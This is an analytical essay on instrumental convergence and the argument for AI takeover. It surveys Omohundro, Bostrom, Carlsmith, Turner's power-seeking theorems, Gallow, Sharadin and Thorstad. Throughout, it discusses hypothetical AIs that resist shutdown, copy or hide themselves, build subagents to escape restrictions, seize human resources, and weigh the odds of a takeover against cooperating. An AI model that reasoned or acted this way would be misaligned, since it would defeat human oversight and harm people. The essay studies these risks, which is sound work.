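# Instrumental convergence in the argument for AI takeover, and whether it matters that an AI might build another AI

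## What is instrumental convergence, and how does it lead to an argument for AI takeover?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and becoming more capable. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea for artificial intelligence between 2008 and 2012, and it is now central to the argument that advanced AI systems could take control from humanity. In this debate, "takeover" means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone.

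Developers might build an AI system whose goal differs from the one they intended. The goal could be pointless without being hostile, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. The argument for AI takeover therefore needs a reason why such a system would have any use for control, and instrumental convergence supplies one. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much that reason proves. They also disagree about whether the danger comes from AI agents and their goals, from any plan ambitious enough to achieve something very hard, or from AIs that build further AIs.

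### Final goals, instrumental goals and a chess robot

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. If a woman buys a plane ticket to attend her sister's wedding in another country, getting the ticket is an instrumental goal, because she would have no use for it if the wedding were on her own street. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference article on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), uses plane tickets to correct the common misreading that agents need a built-in urge to pursue instrumental goals. People can buy tickets without having any such urge, and someone who doesn't know why each passenger is flying can still predict that nearly all of them bought a ticket.

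The standard AI example is a robot whose only final goal is to play chess, which Omohundro (2009) describes in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk. The robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets people reach the switch. It doesn't need to fear death or be told to survive. Similar reasoning gives it grounds to copy itself onto other machines and take other people's resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the self-protection argument to friends, while some adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to object.

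One objection is that an ordinary chess program searches only through board positions, none of which represent the program being switched off. Arbital accepts the general point that a system will not treat extra computing power as useful unless it understands, in effect, that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more hardware. (Arbital allows one exception, in which programmers add hardware, results improve, and training reinforces whatever behaviour came before.) So the argument concerns systems with a fairly rich model of the world and of their own place in it.

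### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) uses "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He begins with self-improvement. A system that makes its own algorithms more efficient will perform better from then on, but a botched change that altered its goal would do equally lasting harm, judged by its current goal. The system therefore has reason to model itself carefully and to state its goal explicitly as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. Omohundro then argues that the system will also tend to act like the rational agent of economics, protect its utility function from tampering, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

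The step to economic rationality is the weakest of these. Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. He expected a self-improving system to find and remove every flaw of this kind if doing so took few resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was less sure that an agent would fix inconsistent beliefs. A clever bookmaker can take money from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, but an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by leaving them that way.

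Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that people sometimes resist through willpower. Most people file tax returns, which avoids trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want, but it would be odd to say that humans have a drive to do so. His own list has five entries, and he gave exceptions to all of them.

| Instrumental goal | Why many final goals favour it | When the reason weakens |
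|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself has little need to keep any one copy running |
| Goal preservation | An agent that keeps its goal will go on acting for it | The agent gains more by binding itself to a promise, or has a final goal about what its own goals should be |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning finds better means | Reliable advice is available, or the improvement costs more than it returns |
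| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent values | Development costs too much, or the technology could threaten the agent's own stability |
| Resources | Matter, energy and time serve almost any project | Rivals already hold the resources, or the agent cannot gather or use them cheaply |

The argument for instrumental convergence can apply even to an agent with a modest goal. Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could spend more resources checking that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximizes expected utility and has nothing better to do will keep checking. Arbital describes an agent to which this reasoning does not apply. Its task can be finished inside a bounded region with bounded effort, and its goal includes a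 penalty for side effects. Such an agent is possible, but engineers would have to build it on purpose, and if they failed, the reasoning would apply again.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute one item on the list, goal preservation. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, goal preservation no longer belongs on the list, but an agent still has the same reasons to gather resources. Resources and survival matter most for the takeover argument. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) suggests that many if not all of the proposed items can be grouped under power, which is roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent that survives keeps some power to pursue its ends, and money, information and intelligence give it more.

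### Why the argument needs the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis is a response to an obvious objection to the takeover argument, which is that a system clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to see that it should not.

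The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs move people to act only when joined with a desire, but it does not depend on that view. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning, and planning is what makes a system powerful. By the same reasoning, even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a system could be an excellent planner without the faculty needed to grasp them.

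Bostrom admits that the thesis has limits. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns only what is possible and does not establish how likely any particular AI is to have a bad goal. Bostrom also notes that it does not imply that giving an AI a goal of one's choice is easy. Tarsney therefore adds a separate claim, alignment difficulty: it is hard to be confident, before releasing an AI agent, that it has the values its developers wanted. He is undecided about whether alignment will be hard.

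Bostrom's closing example combines orthogonality and convergence. A superintelligent system has only one final goal, which is to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with humans as long as that yields the most digits, and an observer would see nothing wrong. If it comes to expect more digits from a world without humans, its behavior changes at once, though its goal stays the same. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the underlying attitude as indifference rather than malice.

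### The takeover argument in five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. **People will build AI systems that are highly capable and that pursue goals by making and carrying out plans.** This is false if developers stop short of such systems, or if the useful ones turn out to work without pursuing goals.
2. **Some of these systems will have misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what their developers intended.** This is false if training reliably instils the intended goals, or if testing catches the failures before release.
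3. **Most such goals favour gaining power.** This is false if misaligned goals tend to be short-term, easy to satisfy, or better served by some course that leaves power alone.
4. **The power they favour includes power over humans.** This is false if a system could get what it needs more cheaply by trade, or by working within limits that people set.
5. **The systems can succeed.** This is false if people, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, can detect and stop the attempt.

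If all five hold, and the systems act on the reasons they have, the outcome is a takeover. The condition about acting is needed because a goal can give an agent a reason to seek power even when the agent has stronger reasons overall not to.

The best-known full version of the argument is in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It has six premises and covers the period up to 2070. One premise is that people will have strong incentives to build the systems in question. These systems must outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They must also plan and have "strategic awareness", meaning that their model of the world represents what they could gain by holding power over people. An ordinary chess program lacks strategic awareness. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by this route at about 5 per cent,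 and raised it to above 10 per cent in May 2022. So a person can regard the argument as extremely important and still think that at least one of its premises is probably false.

The premise about misaligned goals has some experimental support, mostly from small systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a sceptical paper, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that errors of this sort grow into catastrophic ones as systems improve, because language models understand instructions and morals far better than a game-playing agent does. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer told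 only to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is fair evidence that the model knows what people want. Under the orthogonality thesis, though, knowing what people want is different from having it as a goal, and a reply in a conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the means to act.

### Two senses of "AI that builds AI"

None of the five premises mentions an AI building another AI. The phrase covers two things that discussions of takeover often run together.

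In one sense, building another AI is a step in an AI's plan for achieving some goal. In an early example from Omohundro's 2008 talk, developers give an AI an aversion to changing its own code, and it gets around the aversion by building "proxy agents" to run the improved computations instead. According to Arbital, an advanced AI would by default try to build subagents that share its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say a superintelligence would design better versions of itself, hide copies in places nobody would look, and set up factories that need no human workers. The new system may be no more capable than the old one, and may differ only in being somewhere else or free of a restriction.

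In the other sense of AI building AI, AI systems do research that produces more capable systems, which then do the next round of research better. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. It doesn't require any AI system to have a hidden purpose, since a company could run it openly with obedient systems and approve each stage. The loop changes how capable AI systems become, and how soon.

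A misaligned AI that designed a more capable successor would be both pursuing an instrumental goal and engaging in recursive self-improvement, but an argument that relies on one does not automatically establish the other. Carlsmith says he focuses less than some writers on recursive self-improvement, and he does not treat a sudden or concentrated jump in capability as essential to the case for concern.

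The argument may still depend on AI improving itself or building other AI without saying so. Self-improvement might be the explanation for how AI systems became able to defeat every human defence, and building a stronger AI might be the most dangerous step in a power-seeking plan. The early literature gives some reason to suspect this, since Omohundro starts from self-improvement and Bostrom gives cognitive enhancement very high instrumental value when an agent with fairly unbounded goals could become the first superintelligence. But the chess robot's reason to guard its switch doesn't depend on either ability, because even a robot that couldn't change its own code would be unable to play chess once somebody turned it off.

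To settle this, we need to specify whether "most" refers to goals or to plans. Under Arbital's definition, which concerns goals, a strategy is convergent if it looks best for at least 90 per cent of the short computer programs that could serve as workable utility functions. Training does not pick an AI's goal at random from these programs. Rob Bensinger, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), holds that convergence applies to action sequences themselves, so that sequences that push the world into some hard-to-reach state tend to be dangerous whatever goal lies behind them. Evidence for the claim about goals need not support the claim about plans, or vice versa.

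The strength of the claim is also an open question. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for takeover needs the third. Thorstad points out that most people who work for a salary would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it. To test whether AI-building matters to the argument, we can remove the step in which an AI makes another AI from every power-seeking plan, hold capability constant, and ask whether the remaining plans would still end in a takeover.

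## Why would power be useful for most goals?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence in words and examples. Later researchers tried to prove it in small mathematical models, where they can count how many goals favour a given action. Most use a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. It has states, actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. A reward function assigns each state a number and represents the agent's final goal in these proofs.

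A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most total reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An agent with γ close to 0 cares about little beyond the next step, and agents are more patient the closer γ is to 1.

### A hub with three exits

Suppose an agent first has two choices. It can enter "off", a final state that it can never leave, or it can go to a hub and from there to one of three other final states, A, B or C. The agent is perfectly patient, so only the reward of its final state matters to it. We don't know its goal, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution.

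Each final state then has a 1/4 chance of carrying the highest reward. Three of the four lie behind the hub, so going to the hub is the best choice for 3/4 of goals. With k final states behind the hub, the share is k/(k + 1), or 90 per cent for nine states and 99 per cent for ninety-nine. Going to the hub is best for most goals only because it leaves the agent more final states to choose from. The agent doesn't value the hub itself, and "off" is on average no worse than A.

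The share of goals that favor the hub also depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the hub itself gives no reward. Reaching A, B or C takes one more step than reaching "off", so the agent should go to the hub only if γ times the best of the three rewards is higher than the reward for "off". This is true for a fraction 3γ/4 of goals. If γ is below 2/3, switching off is the best choice for most goals.

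### Measuring power and shuffling goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of reasoning into general theorems. They measure an agent's power, its ability to achieve a range of goals, with a quantity that they write in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over goals, of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most total reward the agent can get from state s under a given goal, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent can't control. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

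In the hub world with evenly spread rewards, "off" has a POWER of 1/2, which is the average of a single draw. The hub has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (That this equals the share of goals favouring the hub is a coincidence of the even spread.)

Nobody draws an AI's goals evenly from a distribution, so Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. They call the full set of shuffled versions the reward function's orbit. Here is a goal that favours "off", with three of its shuffled versions.

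| Goal | Off | A | B | C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Off |
| Swap "off" and A | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Hub |
| Swap "off" and B | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | Hub |
| Swap "off" and C | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Hub |

So each goal that favours "off" has three corresponding versions that favour the hub. The whole orbit has 24 versions, and the hub is the best choice in 18 of them. The theorems in the 2019 paper are weaker than this count suggests. They show that, when their conditions hold, the action with more options is the better choice in at least as many versions as the action with fewer.

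One theorem covers every discount rate, but its conditions are hard to meet. The options that follow one action must contain a copy of those that follow the other, meaning that relabelling some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. The agent must also have no other way into either set of states. The hub world doesn't meet the first condition, because every exit from the hub takes an extra step, so none is a copy of "off". If the agent could also stay in the hub forever, staying would be a copy of "off", and the theorem would apply at every discount rate.

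The conditions are easier to satisfy for perfectly patient agents. The conditions then concern only the agent's long-run behaviour, meaning the state it settles in or the states it cycles through. The larger set of long-run behaviours must again contain a copy of the smaller, and the two sets must share no states with any long-run behaviours outside them. These agents therefore tend not to stay forever in any given state. A robot will usually not end up idling in one particular spot in a room, although it may well pass through that spot. It can't leave shutdown once it enters, so to avoid ending up there it must never enter. By the same reasoning, most reward functions make it optimal for Pac-Man to dodge the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

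These results apply to optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also give a case where the action that leads to less POWER is optimal for most goals. One action leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a position with 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of goals. This can happen because POWER measures how well an agent could do on average, while the share of goals depends only on how often an action is best.

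The more serious gap for the takeover argument is that the hub world contains only one agent. An agent can keep its own options open without reducing anyone else's, and the paper does not establish when, if ever, seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents.

### Agents that are far from optimal

These theorems assume an optimal policy, which no real system follows, so they may not apply to anything people will build. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with a property called retargetability. A decision-maker in this paper is any procedure with a setting that someone can change, such as a utility function or the reward signal used in training. Roughly, it is retargetable if changing the setting changes what it chooses.

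More exactly, suppose there is a small set of outcomes and a large one. Suppose also that whenever a setting makes the procedure favour the small set, n rearrangements of that setting make it favour the large set instead, and that no two of these rearranged settings coincide. Then in every orbit, the settings that favour the large set outnumber those that favour the small one by at least n to 1. So at least n/(n + 1) of the settings in the orbit favour the large set or are neutral. In the hub world n is 3, which gives 3/4 again.

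Many procedures pass this test. An agent that always picks the final state with the lowest reward goes to the hub for 3/4 of goals, because the lowest reward is also equally likely to be in any of the four places. An agent that usually picks well but sometimes errs also passes, if its chance of picking a state rises with the state's reward. A "satisficer" picks at random among outcomes that are good enough. With the rewards from the table and a threshold of 5, two states qualify. "Off" is one of the two in half of the shuffled versions, and the agent then picks it half the time, so it ends up behind the hub three times out of four. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that goes to "off" whatever its setting.

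This generality makes the result harder to dismiss, but it also changes what the result means. A procedure that picks a final state at random, with no goal, ends up behind the hub three times in four. Power can't be useful to it, since it isn't trying to do anything, but it can pick a destination and get there. If it instead chose its first action by tossing a coin, it would switch off half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen place and turning a steering wheel at random.

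Reaching a chosen destination takes competence. The paper illustrates this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the treasures' values cannot make it leave. A better algorithm could learn to fetch a sword from another room. Swapping the values of keys and swords would retarget this algorithm, because it would stay for the key in the first room if keys were worth more and leave for the sword if swords were worth more.

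From examples like this, Turner and Tadepalli predict that better training methods will be more retargetable. They also predict that sufficiently advanced methods will produce power-seeking agents for most reward settings, though they call this speculation. This speculation assumes that different training rewards would give the agent different goals, but Turner had already argued that a trained network won't necessarily pursue its reward.

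### What if most of the goals favour "off"?

These theorems all give every shuffled version of a goal equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The hub world shows how much the results depend on the equal weighting.

Suppose developers train the agent to prefer being switched off, and mostly succeed. "Off" has the highest reward in 90 per cent of the goals that training might produce, and A, B and C each have the highest reward in a third of the rest. The map hasn't changed, but the hub is now the best choice for 10 per cent of goals instead of 75 per cent.

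This doesn't refute the theorem. If we swap "off" and A, we get a training process that favours A nine times in ten, and under that process the hub is best for almost 97 per cent of goals. Swapping "off" with B or C gives the same result. So three of the four possible training processes favour the hub, and the average across all four is still 3/4. But the developers are running only the one that favours "off". The figure of 3/4 came from assuming that training is equally likely to rank any of the final states highest.

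Adding more exits can outweigh a bias towards "off", depending on the kind of bias. In this example, goals that put "off" first are 27 times as common as goals that put A first. If that ratio stays fixed while the number of exits grows to 1,000, the hub is best for about 97 per cent of goals, because the alternatives together outweigh the preference for shutdown. But if training makes "off" the favourite nine times in ten however many alternatives exist, adding exits has no effect on how often the hub is best.

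The third premise of the takeover argument is that most misaligned goals favour power. Whether this is true depends partly on training, so no theorem about maps can settle it. Turner and colleagues suggest that goals without bad incentives to seek power may be hard to specify, but they don't prove it. In a 2026 essay, Turner returned to the question of what a trained AI would choose.

### Why an indifferent agent would still take your resources

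One can argue for convergence without counting goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into separate regions. At each step, an agent takes an action in every region. Some actions need resources and others produce them, and the agent can use resources from one region in another. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on how each region ends up. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes that sum.

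An agent that is indifferent to the region where humans live will not necessarily leave them alone. That depends on whether it has access to what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a course of action that may need resources up front but returns more than it uses. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

In the proof, the agent can either leave the human region alone and do the best it can elsewhere with the resources it has, or take extra resources from the human region and use them elsewhere. It loses nothing it values by taking them, because it doesn't care how the human region ends up. So if the extra resources allow a better result elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from the human region.

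A little concern for the human region isn't enough to protect it. If the difference between the region's best and worst possible fates is worth 5 units of utility to the agent, and using the region's resources elsewhere would add 8 units, the agent still takes the resources. The region is safe only if the agent values its fate more than the resources, and cares about it in the right way.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show why in a toy world they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells that contain a 0, a 1 or an X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently leaves an X in that cell. It can use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it cares about some regions more than others.

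If the AI doesn't care about the human region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to work on, it burns all of that region's cells or all but one. If it does care about the region, it turns some cells into 1s and burns others until at most one 0 is left. Either way, humans who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it.

The paper uses the model to answer several critics. Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. But plentiful resources in the asteroid belt don't stop an agent from taking Earth's as well. Abundance would protect us only if taking Earth's resources used up more than it gained, which the paper considers implausible. It estimates that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it contains around 100 million joules of chemical energy.

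Hall and Waser argued that trade and cooperation are convergent too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree for agents that gain more by trading than by taking, but they think this applies to a machine only while it is not much more powerful than all of humanity.

The theorem is sound, but it assumes that a cheap lunch exists. People defend what they have, and if taking it would use up too many resources, there is no cheap lunch and the proof doesn't apply. The model doesn't settle whether an AI could overcome that defence using few resources, which is an empirical question. The model also assumes that the agent knows almost perfectly what its actions will do and that it is outside the world it acts on. The paper acknowledges that this makes self-preservation and self-improvement awkward to represent, so it is much better evidence about acquiring resources than about the other items on Bostrom's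 list.

### Do random desires favour Bostrom's list?

In a draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to argue against most of the list. He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would probably fail and would take time he would rather spend on other things.

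He then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. A desire in his model is a number for each complete way the world could go. His random choice meets three conditions:

- We expect Sia to like every possible world equally well.
- She is as likely to like a world more than that by any given amount as to like it less by the same amount.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

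Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans with different expected consequences. For example, Sia is as likely to prefer a plan to dance the Macarena as a plan to seize the world's computers.

This result is consistent with the hub example. "Switch off" has an even chance of being better than "go to the hub, then to A", and the same is true for B and for C. But "off" has to beat all three to be the best choice, which happens only a quarter of the time. Gallow accepts this effect, and one of the three biases he finds is towards choices that allow more choices later.

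Another is a bias towards keeping one's desires. If Sia keeps them, she can later pick whichever prize she now prefers, whereas a changed Sia might pick the other one. The remaining bias favours plans that leave less to chance. A gamble mixes good worlds with bad ones, so it is less often the very best option than a plan with a certain result. (For this last result, he also assumes that Sia's liking for each world follows the same bell curve.)

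He finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. If anything, he thinks, there is a slight bias against cognitive enhancement, because it makes the future harder to predict. To show that wanting more choices is different from wanting to live, he imagines offering Sia a repeated game of Russian roulette. She can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Far more of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to pull it.

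In the example, an agent can survive without keeping its options open, but only because the safe option leaves it with no further choices. An agent that survives in the real world usually still has many choices to make.

A commenter on the draft objected that its models leave out actions that improve the agent's position later, which are the kind instrumental convergence is about. Suppose an agent has ten turns to move a dial that starts at 0, by up to 1 per turn. It can instead spend its first turn fitting a motor, which lets it move the dial by up to 10 on each later turn. Its goal is to get the dial as close as possible to a target drawn uniformly at random from −100 to 100. It can move the dial at most 10 in either direction without the motor, and 90 with it. Fitting the motor therefore gives a better result for 90 per cent of targets and an equally good one for the rest.

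Gallow replied that two of the biases he had described work in opposite directions in cases like this. More plans begin with gaining power, which favours gaining it, but those plans may leave more to chance, which counts against it. He didn't know which effect would be stronger. The commenter then proposed a world without chance, where an upgrade leaves the number of available actions unchanged, so neither bias could apply.

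In such a world, the answer depends on Gallow's third condition, that how much Sia likes one possible world is no evidence of how much she likes another. His possible worlds record everything, including how she got her result. Ending with the dial at 5 after fitting a motor and ending with it at 5 without one are therefore different worlds, and under this condition her attitudes to them are as unrelated as for any other pair. She has no desire about where the dial ends up, only a separate attitude to each history, so the motor gives her no advantage. Other commenters rejected the condition because they thought similar worlds should have similar value to her.

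They are right that this matters. An agent that wants a disease cured, or more digits of pi, will value many different histories equally because they share a result, and better tools help with such goals. Gallow's proofs are therefore weak evidence about agents that have goals in the ordinary sense. His distinction between what is useful and what is worth pursuing still holds, though. If the motor took nine of the ten turns to fit, the agent would get no further with it than without it. It is still disputed how far the time and effort needed to gain power limit the takeover argument. Thorstad holds that the power-seeking theorems do not establish the strong version of convergence that the argument needs, while Tarsney expects convergence to predict behaviour better where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

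## When would seeking power amount to a takeover?

An AI could find extra power useful and still have no reason to take over. The weak thesis about instrumental convergence is that some extra power would help with most goals. The takeover argument needs the strong thesis that, for most goals AI systems are likely to have, trying to gain enough power to disempower humanity would be worth the actual risks and drawbacks.

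Thorstad calls the weak thesis Goal Realization and his version of the strong one Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He thinks Bostrom moved too quickly from what would help with most goals to what agents would pursue. Agents usually have several goals, he argues, and won't sacrifice all the others for one. He adds that most people would find ruling the world unappealing, whatever their chances of success.

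In Carlsmith's version of the argument, convergence supports two premises. One is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, because it is hard to find a useful goal that power wouldn't help achieve. The other is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Because this second premise is only about some systems, defenders can reply to Thorstad that a takeover needs only one system to succeed, so people could be in danger even if most advanced systems had no interest in ruling them. But a defender who gives up the claim about most systems has to explain why one of the exceptions would be capable enough to win against people and perhaps all the other systems.

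### What a rational attempt requires

Carlsmith groups the conditions for a rational takeover attempt under agency, goals and incentives. The agency conditions are that the AI can search among plans, that its behaviour comes from this search, and that it sticks to a plan long enough to finish it. The second condition may not hold even for a language model that can plan well, because it may produce a particular answer without planning. The search must also include takeover plans. A search for ways to do a task can leave these out, just as someone sent out for coffee doesn't consider seizing the government to make sure of getting it.

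The AI's goals must concern outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful. If the coffee is due in five minutes, a takeover that takes longer can't help. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments are weak here. Companies will train AI systems on tasks that last for months, but it doesn't follow that the systems will care about the whole future.

The remaining condition is that the AI prefers its best takeover plan to its best peaceful alternative. Whether it does depends on how good the alternative is, how much the AI values having taken over, how likely the plan is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how much the AI dislikes what the plan would require it to do.

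Most of this reduces to a simple rule. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and cooperating is worth c. If the AI estimates its chance of success as p, the expected value of an attempt is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so attempting a takeover is better than cooperating only if p is greater than c.

For a particular AI, c is the difference in value between cooperating and failing, divided by the difference in value between succeeding and failing. If success is worth 100 to the AI, cooperation 20 and failure 0, then c is 0.2. If failure is worth −100 instead, c is 120/200, or 0.6. An AI with more to lose by failing therefore needs a higher chance of success before it would seek power rather than cooperate.

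| c | Kind of goal | Example | When an attempt pays, for chances of 50, 90 and 99.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Open-ended, with value that keeps rising as resources grow | Calculating digits of pi with a twentieth of the hardware that a takeover would provide | At all three |
| 0.6 | Partly satisfied already, or held by an agent that badly wants to avoid failure | Running experiments, when people already supply much of the useful equipment | At 90 and 99.5 |
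| 0.99 | Easy to satisfy | Making 32 paperclips, when the clips exist and the AI has checked them | Only at 99.5 |

The pi example assumes that doubling the hardware doubles its value to the AI. If value rises only with the square root of the hardware, the same AI has a c of about 0.22. The paperclip example shows how much can depend on a takeover being almost risk-free. Bostrom's paperclip maker would keep checking its clips if it had no better way to serve its goal, but it would not start a war to check them if the war had a 2 per cent chance of getting them destroyed.

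The value of c depends on the AI's circumstances as well as its goal. Some critics of the takeover argument expect misaligned systems to prefer earning money and buying what they want, because wars are wasteful and other AI systems would fight back. If so, c will be high and p low. This argument is good for an AI that people would allow to trade, but much weaker for one whose developers would retrain it or shut it down as soon as they discovered its goal. Cooperating could be worth little more to that AI than failing, so c could be close to 0 even for a modest goal.

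Dislike of the means can be added to the rule as a cost, k, which the AI pays whether it wins or loses. The attempt then pays only if p is greater than c + k. An AI with a c of 0.6 and an aversion to deception worth 0.3 would need a chance of success above 90 per cent. The weak thesis requires only that c is below 1 for most goals. For the strong thesis to be true, c + k must be below p for most of the goals AI systems are likely to have. (How far AI systems that improve AI would raise p is a separate question.)

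### What is the alternative to extreme resources?

The value of c depends on which alternative we compare with a takeover. The philosopher Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a related problem in Bostrom's argument. As he reconstructs it, the argument assumes that acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources would "promote" almost any goal. Sharadin asks what it means to promote a goal.

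Sharadin concludes that claims about promoting a goal should always name the alternative, so that we say doing one thing rather than another promotes the goal. On one natural view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose the baseline is doing nothing, and a job applicant will get the post if he does nothing but lose it if he even sends a follow-up email. Doing nothing is obviously the way to get the job, yet it can't raise his chances above what they would be if he did nothing. Sharadin also finds counterexamples to two other baselines.

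Sharadin accepts that acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. He doesn't find this worrying, because an AI will rarely have only those two options, and people could even guarantee every agent a basic income. He thinks the more worrying claim, that acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones would promote almost any goal, is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million dollars, and someone who wants to be middle class does worse with the million. On the scale above, c is very close to 1 for the gum buyer. It could exceed 1 for the person who wants to be middle class, in which case no chance of success would be high enough.

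Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating pi, for which more resources do seem better. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. Like Gallow, he also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He argues that pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways.

These are good replies to an argument that claims to assume nothing about an AI's goals, but they are less reassuring about the systems people will want to build. A company that wants more profit, or a laboratory that wants more discoveries, has an open-ended aim, so open-ended goals could be common among AI systems even if they are rare among possible goals. And the more capable an AI is, the less it will be deterred by the difficulty of pursuing extreme resources.

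Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. An AI that aims to count grains of sand hasn't counted any more of them just by acquiring resources, so on this view extreme resources promote few goals. But the same reasoning would exclude much ordinary preparation, such as buying a plane ticket to a wedding. He notes that supporters of the view usually combine it with the view that an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, and they then have to name an alternative to compare the action with.

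### How misaligned would the AI have to be?

Defenders of the takeover argument often support the strong thesis by arguing that people will deploy misaligned systems, and that these systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad objects that a system can be misaligned without being dangerous. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have a goal its developers didn't want, but that goal would hardly lead it to take over the world.

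He describes two faults that would be serious enough to give an AI a reason to take over. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. Suppose a takeover would add 10 units to what an AI achieves, and the AI counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 100. It then has no reason to take over. It would have one if it counted the loss as only 5 (underweighting), or if the gain were 1,000 (swamping).

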